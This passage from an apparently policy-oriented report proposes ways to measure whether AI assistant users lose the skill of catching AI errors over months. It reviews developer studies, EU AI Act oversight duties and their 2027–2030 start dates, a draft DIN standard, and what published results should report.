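The outside evaluator should keep the item bank, so that nobody at the developer can tune the product or its training materials to the test. It should also run the analysis. The contract should let the evaluator publish the results, whatever they are, on a date fixed in advance. It should let the developer remove only confidential information, and the evaluator should be free to say if anything was removed.

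Even with all this in place, six months may be too short for a skill to fade.

### What developers have already done

Developers have already run studies with many of the features this protocol needs. Fang and colleagues had nearly 1,000 people use a chatbot for 28 days and collected more than 300,000 messages. According to the MIT Media Lab, they preregistered the trial and had ethics approval. In a companion study, OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions automatically, so nobody had to read them, and combined the results with user surveys. This method is close to the log analysis in level one, though the study examined people's emotional lives rather than their skill.

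The trial also falls short of level three because it had no group without a chatbot and because four of the paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which made it a partnership rather than an outside evaluation.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the closest precedent for measuring skill. It is the experiment in which some programmers had an AI while learning an unfamiliar code library. Anthropic, which describes the study as its own, reports that the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, spent up to 35 minutes on two coding tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code.

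With so few people, the true difference could be from roughly 4 to 30 points. Participants who kept asking the AI to fix or verify their code averaged 24% on the quiz, while those who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups had four and seven members, and people chose how to use the AI, so this is only weak evidence that the way they used it affected their scores. Participants took the quiz right after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study doesn't resolve whether such scores predict longer-term skill.

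No developer appears to have published a measure of how its users' own skill changes over months. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions covers a longer period than the quiz, but it tracks users' behavior rather than their skill.

Companies have good commercial reasons not to publish this measure. If customers miss more errors after six months with a product, competitors will quote the figure, and customers' lawyers may too. Anthropic has published an unflattering result, so companies don't always hold such results back, but this is weak evidence about the industry because outsiders can't see the studies that companies ran and kept to themselves. If a company publicly registered its study before the first test, outsiders would at least know that the study existed.

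Trattner suggests that organisations buying an AI system ask whether it improves immediate decisions, how performance changes when it is unavailable, and whether repeated use makes people better or worse at working without it later. If a hospital group or government department made answers a condition of purchase, developers would have a commercial reason to run the tests.

### What European law requires

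The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some of those used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Most general writing and coding assistants fall outside this category unless someone uses them for such a purpose. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, and override or stop it. Developers must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

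Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether people catch errors, at the start or after months of use. Awareness is also a low standard, because raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments saw repeated warnings that the assistant could mislead them and still made mistakes by following it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets two starting dates:

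- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The rules will apply to most systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

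A technical standard may come closer to requiring a test. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has a clause titled "Testing for automation bias". The clause shares a page with several others, so it is unlikely to describe a study in much detail. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so the wording may change. Standards are voluntary, but if the EU cites the finished version in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers.

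Langer and colleagues describe regulators as choosing between checklists and empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether the overseer knows about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but a company could satisfy the checklist while its staff missed most errors. A test would reveal that, but it costs more, and its results may not carry over to other settings. They suggest combining the two, with a test where the checklist leaves doubt. The level-one panel would suit that role because it is cheap enough to repeat.

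The AI Act places the awareness duty on the companies that provide AI systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a bank that gives its staff 20 seconds per loan application can undo whatever safeguards the developer has built. Level three would help because it tests people under their actual workplace conditions.

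The protocol could also help developers meet a duty they will have anyway. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that providers of high-risk systems must still maintain a system and a plan for monitoring their products after sale, and that the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. A developer could include the panel in that plan, and the Commission could suggest it in the template.

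### What a published result must state

Trattner lists the minimum that studies of later unaided judgement should report, including the comparison group, the delay before the test and the help people were allowed. A result on error-catching needs those details and several others:

- *The comparison*: who the participants were, how long and how often each group had used the assistant, which other AI they used, and whether the researchers assigned access at random.
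- *The numbers*: how many people started, took each test, turned off the forcing design and left, for each group.
- *The assistant*: which model versions people used during the study, and which versions produced the test outputs.
- *The errors*: the field of work, the number of distinct errors of each type, how many were natural and how many planted, and how experts established the right answers.
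- *The test*: whether it was prompted, what share of outputs were wrong, how long people had, which tools they could use, and how the researchers checked for forbidden help.
- *The scores*: catch rates, false alarm rates, dₐ and the criterion for each group, with intervals for the differences and separate catch rates for each type of error.
- *The rules*: the primary outcome, the smallest effect that matters and the decision rules, with the date of registration and any later changes.
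- *The control*: who paid, who held the data, who could delay or edit the publication, and what they removed.

The developer might report its headline result for level two like this: "After six months, new users assigned to the ordinary interface caught 49% of errors in short research summaries when told to look for them, and those assigned to the forcing design caught 53%. The difference was −4 points (95% interval −7.7 to −0.3). False alarm rates were 18% and 19%." A buyer could judge from this whether the result applies to its own staff. It could not do so if the developer announced only that its users "remain vigilant".
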